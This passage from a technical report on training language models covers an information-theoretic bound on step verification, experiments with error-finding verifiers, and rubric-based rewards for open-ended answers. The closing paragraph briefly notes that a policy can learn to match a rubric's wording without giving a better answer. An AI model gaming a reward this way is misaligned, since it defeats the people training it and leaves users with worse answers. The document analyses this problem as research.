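$$I(Z;Y \mid R) \ge H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y,R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the checks add about the step labels. On the right, $H(D \mid R)$ is the initial uncertainty about the final answer, and $H_b$ converts the error rate into bits of uncertainty. The last term is the uncertainty that would remain even if every step label were known. It is small only when the step labels nearly determine the outcome.

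Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the verifier checks it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and the verifier ends with a 10% error rate. If the step labels fully determine the outcome, the checks must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about those labels. If the step labels predict the outcome with 90% accuracy, the minimum falls to 0.06 bits, and at 80% accuracy the formula doesn't guarantee that the checks contain any information about the labels.

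Even a tight link doesn't guarantee that the verifier finds the right step. If the step labels determine the outcome, any information about the outcome is also information about the labels, so a verifier that wrote only "this solution is wrong" could satisfy the inequality.

The experiments are therefore stronger evidence than the inequality. Two annotators with doctoral-level training reviewed 60 of the verifier's judgements. It had located the first error correctly in 47 and explained it accurately in 38. Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model had simply become better at mathematics, by training the same starting model to solve problems, with rewards for right final answers:

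| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | AIME 2026 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.3% | 63.8 |
| Trained to solve problems | 55.8% | 62.8 |
| Trained to judge final answers | 53.3% | 77.7 |

Models got better at finding errors only when they were trained to judge solutions. Reinforcement learning like that used for R1-Zero may therefore not make a model better at finding faulty steps, even though it uses the same kind of label.

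A related reasoning model's ProcessBench score rose to 85.2 with this training, but its accuracy at choosing among eight solutions rose only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

### Lists of criteria for open-ended answers

In long-form question answering, sentences and outcomes are much less closely linked. An answer about penicillin, for example, has no single result to check, and an overall preference also depends on tone, length and what the answer leaves out. Correct true/false labels for every sentence would therefore not be enough to predict the preference with certainty.

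Disagreement between people adds to this. In CH-Wang and colleagues' study, two annotators agreed on just under three quarters of pairs. If all annotators disagree with the majority at the same rate, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would be wrong about an individual annotator's choice about one time in six. This error rate corresponds to 0.63 bits of uncertainty, a term that appears twice in Fan and colleagues' inequality, so the inequality gives no guarantee even for a perfect judge.

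Rubrics offer a middle course between one overall judgement and a label on every sentence. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual reward as a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y)$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ scores answer $y$ to prompt $x$ on criterion $c_k$, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. A rubric for the penicillin question might score the two answers from the beginning of this report as follows:

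| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names Alexander Fleming | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gives the year as 1928 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Places the discovery in London | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that a mould killed bacteria on a plate | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Does not credit Fleming with purifying the drug | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | 6 | 5 | 4 |

Unlike true/false sentence labels, a rubric can penalise an answer for leaving something out. But it won't penalise a false claim that the rubric's author didn't anticipate, so Answer A could add that Fleming was French and still score 5.

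The reward usually applies to the whole answer, so training with this rubric would still make A's false sentence about purification more likely whenever A scored above average. Some methods use the total score as a reward in GRPO, and others use checklist scores to choose pairs for DPO. A few use separate criteria for each reasoning step, which again raises the problem of dividing an answer into suitable units.

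A fixed list of principles can cover every prompt, or a language model can write a new rubric for each one, for instance by comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one. Shan and Shao note that yes/no criteria are easy to add up but coarse, while written critiques are more detailed but hard to turn into a number. Criteria with several described levels fall in between.

A language model usually does the scoring, so DeepSeek's objection to learned rewards applies here too. A policy can learn to match the wording of the criteria without giving a better answer. Updating the rubric as the policy changes may help, but Shan and Shao warn that the criteria can then drift from their original purpose.
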